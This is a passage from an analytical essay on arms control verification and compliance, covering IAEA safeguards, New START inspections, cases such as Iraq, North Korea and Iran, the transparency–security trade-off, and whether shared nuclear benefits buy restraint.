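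The second step is accounting, which compares a plant's records with a physical count of its material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. Its records should show 520 kg. If the count finds 519 kg, the missing kilogram is "material unaccounted for". A small difference may be only measurement error, especially where the material is a liquid or powder. But in a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so accounting alone cannot protect a plant of that size.

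Seals and cameras cover the time between inspections. A broken seal shows that somebody opened a container, and a camera shows whether anybody moved it. As long as both keep working, inspectors have what they call continuity of knowledge and do not have to measure everything again.

Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items and measure a sample of them. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms lists the tricks they look for, such as falsified shipping records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another plant until the inspectors leave. It also gives a 50 percent chance of detecting gross defects in fresh fuel as an example of how thorough a check might be. By the formula above, that chance is enough to make cheating unprofitable whenever the loss from getting caught is at least as large as the gain.

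Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories. Enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, leaves microscopic dust that is very hard to clean away. If a plant has declared enrichment to 5 percent and the dust contains particles enriched to 60 percent, somebody has made or brought in material that the state did not report.

The agency bases its deadlines on how much material a bomb needs and how long a state would take to turn that material into bomb parts. The quantities and times below come from the glossary, and the deadlines are the agency's traditional ones.

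| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Traditional deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

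*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that these deadlines determine how often inspectors come. The deadlines are too long for the most dangerous material. A state that stole metal the day after an inspection could finish its parts about three weeks before the deadline. But the conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and it would risk discovery while doing so. They also leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

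In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field activities at over 1,300 locations. It could not draw a conclusion about 15 states because old protocols exempt countries with little or no nuclear material from most checks.

### How the United States and Russia checked New START

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year, each government gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations and an identification number for each missile and bomber. When either government moved, converted or destroyed one, it notified the other, usually within days. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in the treaty's first twelve years.

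Each side could also make 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at sites with only stored or converted ones. Inspectors named the base after they arrived in the country, and the hosts then had to stop moving missiles there. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide the design.

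Satellites provided an independent check, and the treaty banned both sides from interfering with them or hiding weapons from them. A state that cheated would have had to keep the database, the notifications and the satellite pictures consistent, and would still have risked an inspector choosing a missile that exposed the violation.

Even a small sample can deter large-scale cheating. Suppose Russia put extra warheads on 10 percent of its missiles and American inspectors picked one missile at random on each of ten visits a year. They would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The chance would fall below the 25 percent threshold only if Russia overloaded fewer than about 3 percent of its missiles, and a violation that small would hardly affect the balance between arsenals this large.

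Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, although the treaty ran until 2026. The State Department reported in January 2023 that it could no longer be sure Russia had stayed under the warhead limit, but it did not believe that any excess was large. American officials could still count missile silos and submarines by satellite, so they mainly lost information about the warheads inside.

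### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, inspectors went to Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, about twice a year to check its declared reactor fuel. Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment and bomb design in other buildings there and at secret plants elsewhere. The inspectors had no practical way to inspect places Iraq had not declared. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) notes that Iraq also hid the extent of its programme from American intelligence.

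After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel for a single weapon, which it hoped to finish by about April 1991. Inspectors found all the fuel in place in November 1990. Their visits were about six months apart, so Iraq might have finished the weapon before the next visit if the Gulf War had not interrupted the work.

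Iraq's defeat gave UN inspectors far greater powers, but they still missed parts of the nuclear programme and most of the biological one until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. By then the programmes were nearly over. Chayes argues that the inspectors' presence until 1998 may have helped persuade Saddam to give up his weapons, and points out that the UN team sent back before the 2003 invasion assessed those weapons more accurately than American intelligence did.

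In 1993 the IAEA began a review of its methods, called Programme 93+2. Some of the changes it proposed, such as taking environmental samples at declared plants, needed no new legal powers. The others became the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already at the site.

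### What the laboratory found in North Korea

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel in one operation in 1990. The agency tested the claim by dating the plutonium. The isotope plutonium-241 decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of 14.35 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when it took place. About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium after one year, and about 13.5 percent after three.

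The samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste supposedly from the same operation. The analysis could not show whether the hidden amount was grams or kilograms. To find out, the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the NPT.

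Inspection succeeded technically but failed to deter North Korea, which had probably underestimated what the laboratories could do and so expected a lower p than the real one. Publishing an inspection method deters cheating better than keeping it secret, although it also lets cheats learn what to avoid.

The IAEA has found six states in non-compliance. In every case except North Korea, something other than routine inspection first revealed the problem.

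| State | How the breach first came to light | What inspectors added |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Searches after its defeat in 1991 | Found and dismantled much of the programme |
| Romania | Disclosure by a new government | Confirmed a small plutonium experiment |
| North Korea | IAEA analysis of samples | Made the discovery |
| Libya | Its own disclosure, after secret talks with Britain and the United States | Checked the programme and its dismantling |
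| Iran | An exile group's announcement in 2002 | Found enriched particles that contradicted Iran's account |
| Syria | Israel's bombing of a building in 2007 | Found uranium particles at the site |

This record leaves out the cheating that inspection may have prevented, so it may make inspection look less effective than it is. No state is known to have taken a significant quantity of declared material while inspectors were regularly checking it. The cheats mostly built secret plants, which cost more, took longer, and could be exposed by spies, defectors or satellites. The evidence suggests that safeguards are good at protecting declared material and much weaker at finding what a state has never declared. The Additional Protocol narrows this gap, but only in the states that accept it.

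### Inspectors from the country next door

Argentina and Brazil each developed uranium enrichment outside international inspection in the 1980s, and neither had joined the NPT. Both returned to civilian rule, and their presidents began to visit each other's nuclear plants. In 1991 the two governments set up a joint agency, ABACC, which sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. They also accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The mutual inspections are in addition to the IAEA's, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a project of Hiroshima Prefecture.

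Each country thus gets information from its own experts, who have a strong incentive to look hard. ABACC does not explain the end of the rivalry, because the political change came first and both governments had already decided to cooperate. Its record is better evidence that inspection reassures than that it deters. The inspections let two governments that had lost interest in a bomb prove it to each other, and they have continued through many changes of president.

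Inspection has limits even in cooperative states. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the whole of its new centrifuges at Resende, saying it had to protect its technology. The agency settled for a view of the pipes and valves around them, which was enough to track the uranium going in and out.

### Treaties with nobody to check

Soon after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, it expanded its weapons programme, using a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height and could produce anthrax by the tonne. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

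American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant. Satellites were little help, because a weapons laboratory and a vaccine plant can look the same from above. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. By then, the largest known violation of any arms control treaty had lasted about twenty years.

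The Soviet case fits the formula well, since p was low and the military thought the weapons valuable. But the formula also has to explain how the other members behaved. The convention has almost as many members as the NPT, although nobody inspects them. Some others also cheated, including South Africa, a member since 1975, which ran a smaller secret programme in the 1980s. Most members, as far as anyone knows, have never had one. The Ottawa treaty also attracted more than 160 members, who report on their own compliance.

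Fear of inspectors cannot explain why so many states joined these treaties, and it probably explains little about why most of them comply. A state that sees no use for a weapon gains nothing by cheating (G is zero or less), even if it would never be caught (p is zero). Inspection matters for the minority of states that are tempted to cheat and for rivals who need reassurance. Even so, violators of an unverified treaty are hard to detect, and an observer in 1985 could have counted the Soviet Union as a compliant member.

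The Partial Test Ban Treaty has no inspectors either, but its members can check it from a distance, because an explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris across borders. In the early 1960s, members could not reliably distinguish small underground tests from earthquakes. Chayes recalls that the United States demanded seven on-site inspections as part of a comprehensive ban and the Soviet Union resisted. She thinks the world might have had such a ban if Washington had accepted fewer. Instead, the treaty banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside.

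### The inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection right in any global treaty. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the accused state's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors enter. It has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them into the site.

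No member has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, even though the United States has publicly accused several members of violations and Britain accused Russia after the Salisbury poisoning. These accusations make it hard to believe that the threat of inspection works so well that nobody needs to request one. A government that makes a request might have to reveal its intelligence, could look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and invites a request in return.

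The United States also weakened the threat of inspection. Chayes writes that the Senate attached 28 conditions when it approved the convention, including a right to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds and a ban on taking samples out of the country. She feared that other states would copy them. In the formula, a right of inspection raises p only if somebody is willing to use it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is often reluctant even to name violations it has found because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

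### Why governments refuse inspectors

Rivals seldom inspect each other, even though inspection could solve the problem of cheating and spare both sides an expensive arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because an inspection that reveals whether a state is cheating may also reveal to its rival how to attack it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. The watching state can rely on its own satellites and spies, or the other can open itself to inspectors. Both states gain if the first complies and the second rewards it with better terms. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state will not cheat in secret as long as

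[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λW − k

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total the two sides save by having an agreement, which is also the most the first state can receive as a reward for complying. W is how much better off that state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and k is what the attempt costs. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

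Let S = 10, W = 50 and k = 1. If λ is 0.1, the condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 4, so the watching state needs at least a 33 percent chance of detection. If λ is 0.2, the condition becomes 2 + 8τ ≥ 9, and the required chance rises to 88 percent. A state that can arm twice as fast must therefore accept much closer monitoring. This is why a country with advanced nuclear technology needs stricter inspection than one with none. The model also implies that a limit of a hundred warheads is easier to verify than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less.

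Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat. The first state could open up until it had no hope of cheating successfully. In practice, beyond a certain level of openness, the other state would learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to reassure the inspecting state, but not so much that it endangers the inspected one. If the inspecting state needs a 60 percent chance of detecting cheating, but any inspection that gives more than a 40 percent chance would expose the other's defences, no such level exists.

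### The evidence for the trade-off

Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, so American officials assumed it had something to hide. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings show that he feared for his safety. The United States was trying to overthrow him, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also ran his bodyguard. Inspectors could not rule out a secret programme without searching his palaces and questioning the people who protected him. Both sides would have been better off with an agreement than with the 2003 war.

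Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have tracked this. Britain refused inspections, partly because it did not want France to learn how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

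Under the naval treaties, states mostly kept to the limits where detection was easy and cheated where it was difficult, as the formula predicts. Spies could easily count battleships but were bad at measuring them, and the violations that Downs and colleagues describe were ships heavier than the rules allowed. Coe and Vaynman regard such excesses as marginal, though they still fit the pattern.

Cold War talks in 1964 on freezing missile numbers failed, but SALT I succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which let each side count the other's fixed launchers without entering the country. The INF Treaty covered smaller missiles on trucks, which could be hidden from satellites, so it needed inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" and then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms.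 The final treaty gave each side continuous access to only one missile factory. At the Soviet plant, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

It is less clear that better inspection procedures made the INF Treaty possible. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had also decided that the Soviet military was exaggerating the dangers of inspection, and Chayes recalls that by 1986 Gorbachev was offering more inspection than Washington would accept. A government worries less about what a rival learns when it does not expect the rival to attack. Political relations may therefore determine how severe the trade-off is, and the theory does little to explain what changes those relations. In older research, Nancy Gallagher argues that domestic politics matters more, because opponents of a treaty can always demand more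 inspection than the other side will accept. Coe and Vaynman reply that this tactic works only because the trade-off is real.

They suggest three things that should ease the trade-off. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state is complying and keep everything else secret, if neither side can infiltrate it. Better sensors reduce the need for visits. Open societies are also easier to watch from outside. The trade-off also depends on what a treaty limits. Plants that make plutonium or enrich uranium are large, few and often civilian, whereas workshops that turn the material into bombs can be small and sit inside military bases. IAEA safeguards concentrate on the material, where inspectors learn the most about cheating and the least about a country's defences.

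### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors can quickly lose track of a state's nuclear material, as they did in Iran. On 13 June 2025, the day Israel began its attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, all but 8 kg of which its inspectors had verified. The 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In June 2026, the IAEA reported that it could not say what the stockpile's size, composition or location was.

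Little had changed by the autumn. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran allowed none at all in the quarter before that, according to *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), a joint statement by the UK and three allies. The agency's traditional deadline for detecting the loss of such material is one month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check for seventeen months.

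Inspectors have also never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it still does not know the plant's "exact location". In commercial satellite pictures, the agency had noticed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium, but it could not tell from them what the vehicles were carrying.

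Iran told the agency in February 2026 that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". This is an extreme form of the trade-off, because a report on which plants survived and where the uranium is now would help anyone planning another attack. The United States and Israel attacked again later that month. But physical danger alone does not explain the refusal. The first round of strikes left 13 declared facilities untouched, and Iran let inspectors into some of them before the second round. From the second round to early June 2026, it admitted them only to the three facilities at Bushehr, although it had reported attacks on that site in March and April. Iran may be protecting its secrets from attackers, hiding a diversion, or maintaining the uncertainty to use in bargaining, and inspectors cannot tell which.

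Inspectors sometimes lose access for reasons that don't suggest cheating. In a June 2026 statement to the IAEA Board, the EU expressed regret that the agency had again been unable to confirm that all of Ukraine's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Russia's invasion had cut inspectors off from some of the material, but Ukraine was cooperating and the inspectors had found nothing suspicious.

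In Iran, the agency can be certain that the state is breaking its safeguards agreement without knowing whether it is making a bomb. The formula treats detection as a single event, but these are two separate discoveries, and inspectors have to detect bomb-making in time. The strikes may also have reduced the penalty for being caught, because a government that has already suffered bombing and sanctions has less left to lose. Inspectors would therefore need a higher chance of detection to deter it, and they now have almost none.

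## The view that shared benefits buy restraint

Supporters of benefit-sharing argue that states comply with treaties because membership brings reactors, fuel, training and trade, which they could lose by breaking the rules. They therefore want treaties to offer members such benefits.

The threshold for deterring a cheat, G/(G + L), shows when such a benefit would work. With a gain (G) of 10 and a loss (L) of 5, inspectors need a 67 percent chance of catching a cheat. If other states would also withdraw a benefit worth 20 from a cheat, L rises to 25 and the required chance falls to 29 percent. If the cheat could get three-quarters of that benefit from another supplier, L would rise only to 10 and the required chance would be 50 percent. A benefit therefore restrains a state only if others would take it away and nobody else would replace it.

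### From Atoms for Peace to Article IV

The United States at first tried to keep nuclear technology to itself, partly because the same industry could serve both power stations and bombs. The Soviet Union and Britain built bombs anyway. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a different policy, "Atoms for Peace", to the UN General Assembly. The nuclear powers would give uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for use in electricity, medicine and farming.

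Eisenhower had motives besides preventing the spread of the bomb. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the plan was also meant to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks, draw public attention away from its military uses, and shape the new world order.

The IAEA never became the fuel bank that Eisenhower described, because suppliers preferred to deal with customers directly, through bilateral nuclear cooperation agreements. Typically the supplier provides a reactor, fuel or training, and the recipient promises to use them only for peaceful purposes, to admit inspectors, and to ask permission before it extracts plutonium from used fuel or passes the technology on. American officials saw early on that this gave them influence. In a 1957 National Security Council report, quoted in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to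 Proliferation* (Miller 2017), they expected American leadership in the field to "enhance general acceptance of effective safeguards". The Soviet Union used fuel supplies to control its allies' nuclear programmes in much the same way.

Euratom went further and gave a single agency the exclusive right to sign contracts for its members' nuclear fuel. If a company breaks the safeguards rules, the European Commission can withdraw its aid or its nuclear material. But the Euratom treaty does not forbid weapons, and France, a founding member, tested a bomb in 1960. France had its own uranium and had designed its own reactors to produce plutonium, so its partners had little to withhold.

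Article IV of the NPT gives members a right to peaceful nuclear technology but does not limit the technology to them. The treaty lets members sell to outsiders as long as inspectors can check the material and equipment sold. A country could therefore stay out of the treaty, import a reactor under safeguards, and build a bomb in another plant that nobody inspected.

Suppliers did not favour members in practice either. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 cooperation agreements in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) and found that strategic interests explained them far better than concern about the spread of weapons. Suppliers tended to help their allies and their enemies' enemies. According to his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, and states that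 had legally renounced them were less likely to. For most of the Cold War, then, the benefits did not go mainly to the states that had accepted restraint.

### What the IAEA gives away

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is the part of the bargain that reaches the most countries. It supports about 150 countries and territories, mainly through a voluntary fund with a target of a little under €100 million a year. That comes to roughly €650,000 per recipient, while a large power reactor costs several billion euros.

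The agency spends about half of the money on health and farming. It trains cancer doctors, supplies radiotherapy equipment, and helps farmers control pests by releasing male insects sterilised with radiation. Much of the rest goes to radiation safety. Nuclear power gets a small share, mostly for planning and training.

American officials present this aid as a reward for restraint. In *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, a speech to an IAEA conference in Vienna, Ford (2018) described it as one of the benefits that the non-proliferation regime brings to developing countries. But a country qualifies by joining the IAEA, not the NPT, so India, Israel and Pakistan are eligible too. The IAEA's Board can also cut off the aid. In 2007, after the Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran, the Board stopped or restricted 22 of the country's 55 projects, but Iran continued to enrich uranium.

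Politics also affects who gets the money. Countries that disagree with the United States have been more likely to receive aid while sitting on the IAEA's Board or after making concessions over nuclear weapons. This suggests that the programme can be used to reward small favours. Grants of this size seem very unlikely to persuade a government to give up a bomb it wanted, but they may be reason enough for a poor country with no such ambition to join and accept inspections.

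### How suppliers attached conditions

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, exposed the weakness of the early agreements. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor from Canada, with heavy water from the United States. It had promised both countries that it would use these supplies peacefully, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear sales.

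The most important rule came later, in 1978, when the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of the buyer's nuclear plants, including those the buyer had built itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992. A country with a secret or uninspected weapons programme could no longer buy a reactor by letting inspectors into that reactor alone. The Group's rules are not legally binding, however, and each government applies them through its own export laws.

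The condition matters because few countries can supply themselves. Miller counted 31 countries with working nuclear power programmes in 2017. Only twelve countries made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common kind, and eleven of those twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A country that wants to avoid this dependence can enrich its own uranium, but this attracts suspicion because enrichment plants can also make material for a bomb.

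The United States has sometimes demanded more. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes agreements in which the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan promised not to make nuclear fuel at all, which supporters call the "gold standard". A supplier that asks for too much may lose the sale to a competitor with looser rules. New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* sets out the American view that a US agreement always does more for non-proliferation than a rival supplier's deal with the same customer. This view may be correct, but it weakens Washington's negotiating position, because a customer who knows that the United States would rather offer easy terms than lose the contract has little reason to accept strict ones.

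Since 2000 the Chemical Weapons Convention has barred its members from almost all trade with non-members in a list of chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. One of them is thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. In 1997 the American chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and lobbied for the convention. The Senate approved the convention five days before it entered into force.

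Four countries remain outside the treaty: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. The trade limits have not persuaded them to join, but as a treaty gains members, non-members have fewer sellers to buy from. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also cite the help with peaceful chemistry that the OPCW gives its members, and conclude that such benefits encourage states to take part. Their case studies describe what the treaties offer but do not show that any country joined because of it. The lobbying in Washington is better evidence that a benefit can affect a government's decision.

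### Countries that needed the fuel

Sweden planned from the late 1940s to use the same reactors to generate electricity and make plutonium for weapons. But its heavy water came from the United States, and using it for a bomb would have violated the spirit of their agreement. By 1963 Swedish officials had also worked out that light-water reactors running on American enriched uranium would be cheaper. The United States was keeping the price of that uranium low to encourage countries to choose such reactors. The fuel came with inspections, and the plutonium from these reactors was less suitable for weapons. Sweden's nuclear programme, designed partly to produce a bomb, had thus become dependent on the United States. Miller regards this dependence as one significant cause of Sweden's restraint among several.

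The evidence from Taiwan is more direct. Taiwan imported more than 80 percent of its energy in the 1970s and was building nuclear plants to reduce its need for oil. In 1977 its officials met to discuss American demands over its nuclear programme. Most said that Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Miller takes this account from a master's thesis, so it needs some caution, but it is a rare record of officials giving this reason among themselves.

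South Korea faced similar pressure after the 1973 oil crisis. Canada threatened to withhold power reactors unless South Korea gave up its plan for a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, and the United States also threatened to cut off supplies. Washington was threatening to withdraw its security guarantees to both countries too, so nobody can say how much the threat to fuel supplies contributed on its own.

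Shared benefits can create a group inside a country that wants to keep the rules, as they did in Japan. The nuclear industry and its allies in government became powerful, and they needed foreign uranium and technology. After North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, Japanese industry officials opposed even discussing nuclear weapons, because the discussion might endanger their reprocessing plans.

Miller admits that these are easy cases for the theory. All four countries were friendly with the United States and stood to lose more than electricity. In the 1994 Agreed Framework, the United States made a similar offer to a hostile government, North Korea, which froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, but during that time North Korea was also looking for a way to enrich uranium. Construction of the reactors had barely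 begun when the deal collapsed, so North Korea never came to depend on them.

### Does nuclear aid spread the bomb?

The most serious objection to benefit-sharing is that it gives countries the means to break the promise it is supposed to reward. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argues that countries that receive help with peaceful nuclear technology are more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they face security threats. The help makes a bomb cheaper and creates a group of scientists and officials who may want to build one. On this view, even training scientists or supplying a research reactor is risky.

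Fuhrmann's dissertation, which contains an earlier version of this research, estimates how the number of cooperation agreements a country had accumulated affected its risk of starting a weapons programme in each year from 1950 to 2000. The estimates adjust for wealth, industry, rivalries and several other factors. Each extra agreement raised the risk by 11 or 12 percent, depending on which list of weapons programmes Fuhrmann used. With the first list, a long-running rivalry with another state raised the risk by 868 percent and an industrial economy raised it by 325 percent.

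Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978. Fuhrmann calculates that this raised its risk of starting a weapons programme by 88 percent, adding 11 percent for each of the eight additional agreements. In this kind of model the increases multiply, so the correct figure is closer to 130 percent (1.11⁸ ≈ 2.3). The risk is still small because it starts so low. In Miller's data, a country without a power reactor had about a 0.2 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year, and multiplying that by 2.3 gives less than 0.5 percent.

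The estimate also depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, each agreement raises the risk by less than 2 percent. The number of agreements is a crude measure of help, since an agreement to share knowledge counts as much as one to deliver a reactor. Luxembourg, which has never had a nuclear power plant, had signed 63 agreements by 2000, while India had signed 39. A government that already wants a bomb also has an extra reason to sign agreements, so the wish for a weapon may explain some of the help.

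*International Security* published both Fuhrmann's article and *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), an exchange about it between Fuhrmann and four other scholars. In other work, Matthew Kroenig blames a much narrower, more sensitive kind of help: bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and plants for enrichment or reprocessing. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can safely share most nuclear technology and withhold the rest, whereas Fuhrmann's argument implies that no kind is safe to share. In his dissertation, Fuhrmann tested the narrower explanation and found that sensitive help clearly predicted the start of a weapons programme in only one version of the model. Sensitive help may still matter more at a later stage, when a state is trying to finish a bomb.

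In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) examined the IAEA's own aid, which earlier studies had left out. They found more weapons programmes among countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel. This fits the narrower explanation better, because fuel-cycle projects are a small part of what the agency does. The finding gives no reason to worry about cancer clinics or insect control. But governments ask the IAEA for the projects they want, and one interested in a bomb would ask for help with the fuel cycle.

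Hymans (2011) argues, against Fuhrmann, that civil nuclear cooperation can "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's capacity to build weapons. Miller accepts that nuclear energy makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also makes a secret programme easier to notice and gives the country more to lose.

He tested this on 6,198 observations, each covering one country in one year between 1954 and 2000. Countries with a power reactor running or under construction started weapons programmes in 0.51 percent of those years, compared with 0.20 percent for other countries. Once he allowed for wealth and industry, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Seven of his nine models linked nuclear energy to a lower risk, but none showed a clear effect in either direction.

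These percentages are based on only 15 new weapons programmes, four of them in countries with reactors. With so few cases, Miller could easily have missed a moderate effect, as he acknowledges. The history of individual countries supports him more strongly. Twenty-eight countries had power programmes and never seriously pursued a bomb. Only five began a power programme before a weapons programme, and of those only Argentina had a reactor running when its weapons programme began. Countries that did seek a bomb succeeded in four of nine cases with an energy programme and three of eight without one.

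Miller also looked at 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking nuclear weapons. The assessments underestimated a country's progress 15 percent of the time if it had a nuclear energy programme and 52 percent of the time if it did not. But the assessments of countries with energy programmes were not much more accurate overall, because they overestimated progress far more often. These false alarms also hurt a would-be proliferator, since they bring outside pressure sooner.

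Miller and Fuhrmann disagree less than their titles suggest, because Fuhrmann counts agreements and Miller counts power reactors. More than twenty countries signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a plant. These countries might have gained trained scientists without coming to depend on foreign fuel. Fuhrmann notes that nobody can take knowledge back once a country has it. In the formula, training can make cheating easier without adding to the loss from getting caught, whereas fuel adds to that loss for as long as the country must buy it from abroad.

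### India's exemption

India is the best test of whether benefits must be reserved for members. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to resume nuclear trade, although India was still outside the NPT. Fuhrmann's dissertation explains the deal as an American attempt to balance China. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule on full inspection. India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to IAEA inspection, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It kept its weapons and the reactors that supply them. Critics argued that imported fuel for power stations would free India's own uranium for bombs.

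If members stayed in the NPT only because outsiders could not get the same benefits, some should have reconsidered their membership after India received its exemption in 2008. None has left since. But this does not show that benefits are irrelevant, because the exemption applied only to India. Although it made membership look less fair, a member that left to build a bomb could not expect the same terms and would still risk losing its fuel.

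Exclusive benefits matter more for persuading outsiders to join, and here too the Indian case is discouraging. India had little access to foreign fuel and technology for most of the years between 1974 and 2008. By the end, a uranium shortage had cut its reactors to about half their capacity, but it still refused to give up its weapons in return for normal trade. Pakistan asked for the same exemption India had received and was refused, but China kept building power reactors there, arguing that an older agreement covered them. Suppliers had shown that an outsider could wait for better terms or find a seller with its own reasons to offer them.

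### What a state cannot easily replace

Fuel and reactor services are probably the strongest benefit of nuclear cooperation. A country with many light-water reactors and no enrichment plant needs them for decades, and only a few suppliers can provide them. But a cut-off works slowly, because a reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings and a government can stockpile fuel in advance. Suppliers also have to agree to the cut-off. Russia, for example, delivered the first fuel for Iran's Bushehr plant in December 2007, almost two years after the IAEA's Board had reported Iran to the Security Council.

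The chemical trade limits have a different weakness, which is that they apply automatically to countries outside the convention but not to a member that cheats. They therefore give a state with a chemical industry a good reason to stay in the convention, but much less reason to comply with it. Syria remained a member after investigators blamed its air force for chemical attacks. The other members took away its vote in 2021, but the trade limits did not automatically apply to it.

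Dependence can also end. Taiwan shut its last operating reactor in May 2025, so the threat that worried its officials in 1977 would now have little effect. South Korea still gets about 30 percent of its electricity from nuclear plants and imports the enriched uranium for them. In November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. If South Korea builds those plants, it will have less to fear from a fuel cut-off and will be able to build a bomb more quickly.

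## The view that powerful states enforce the rules

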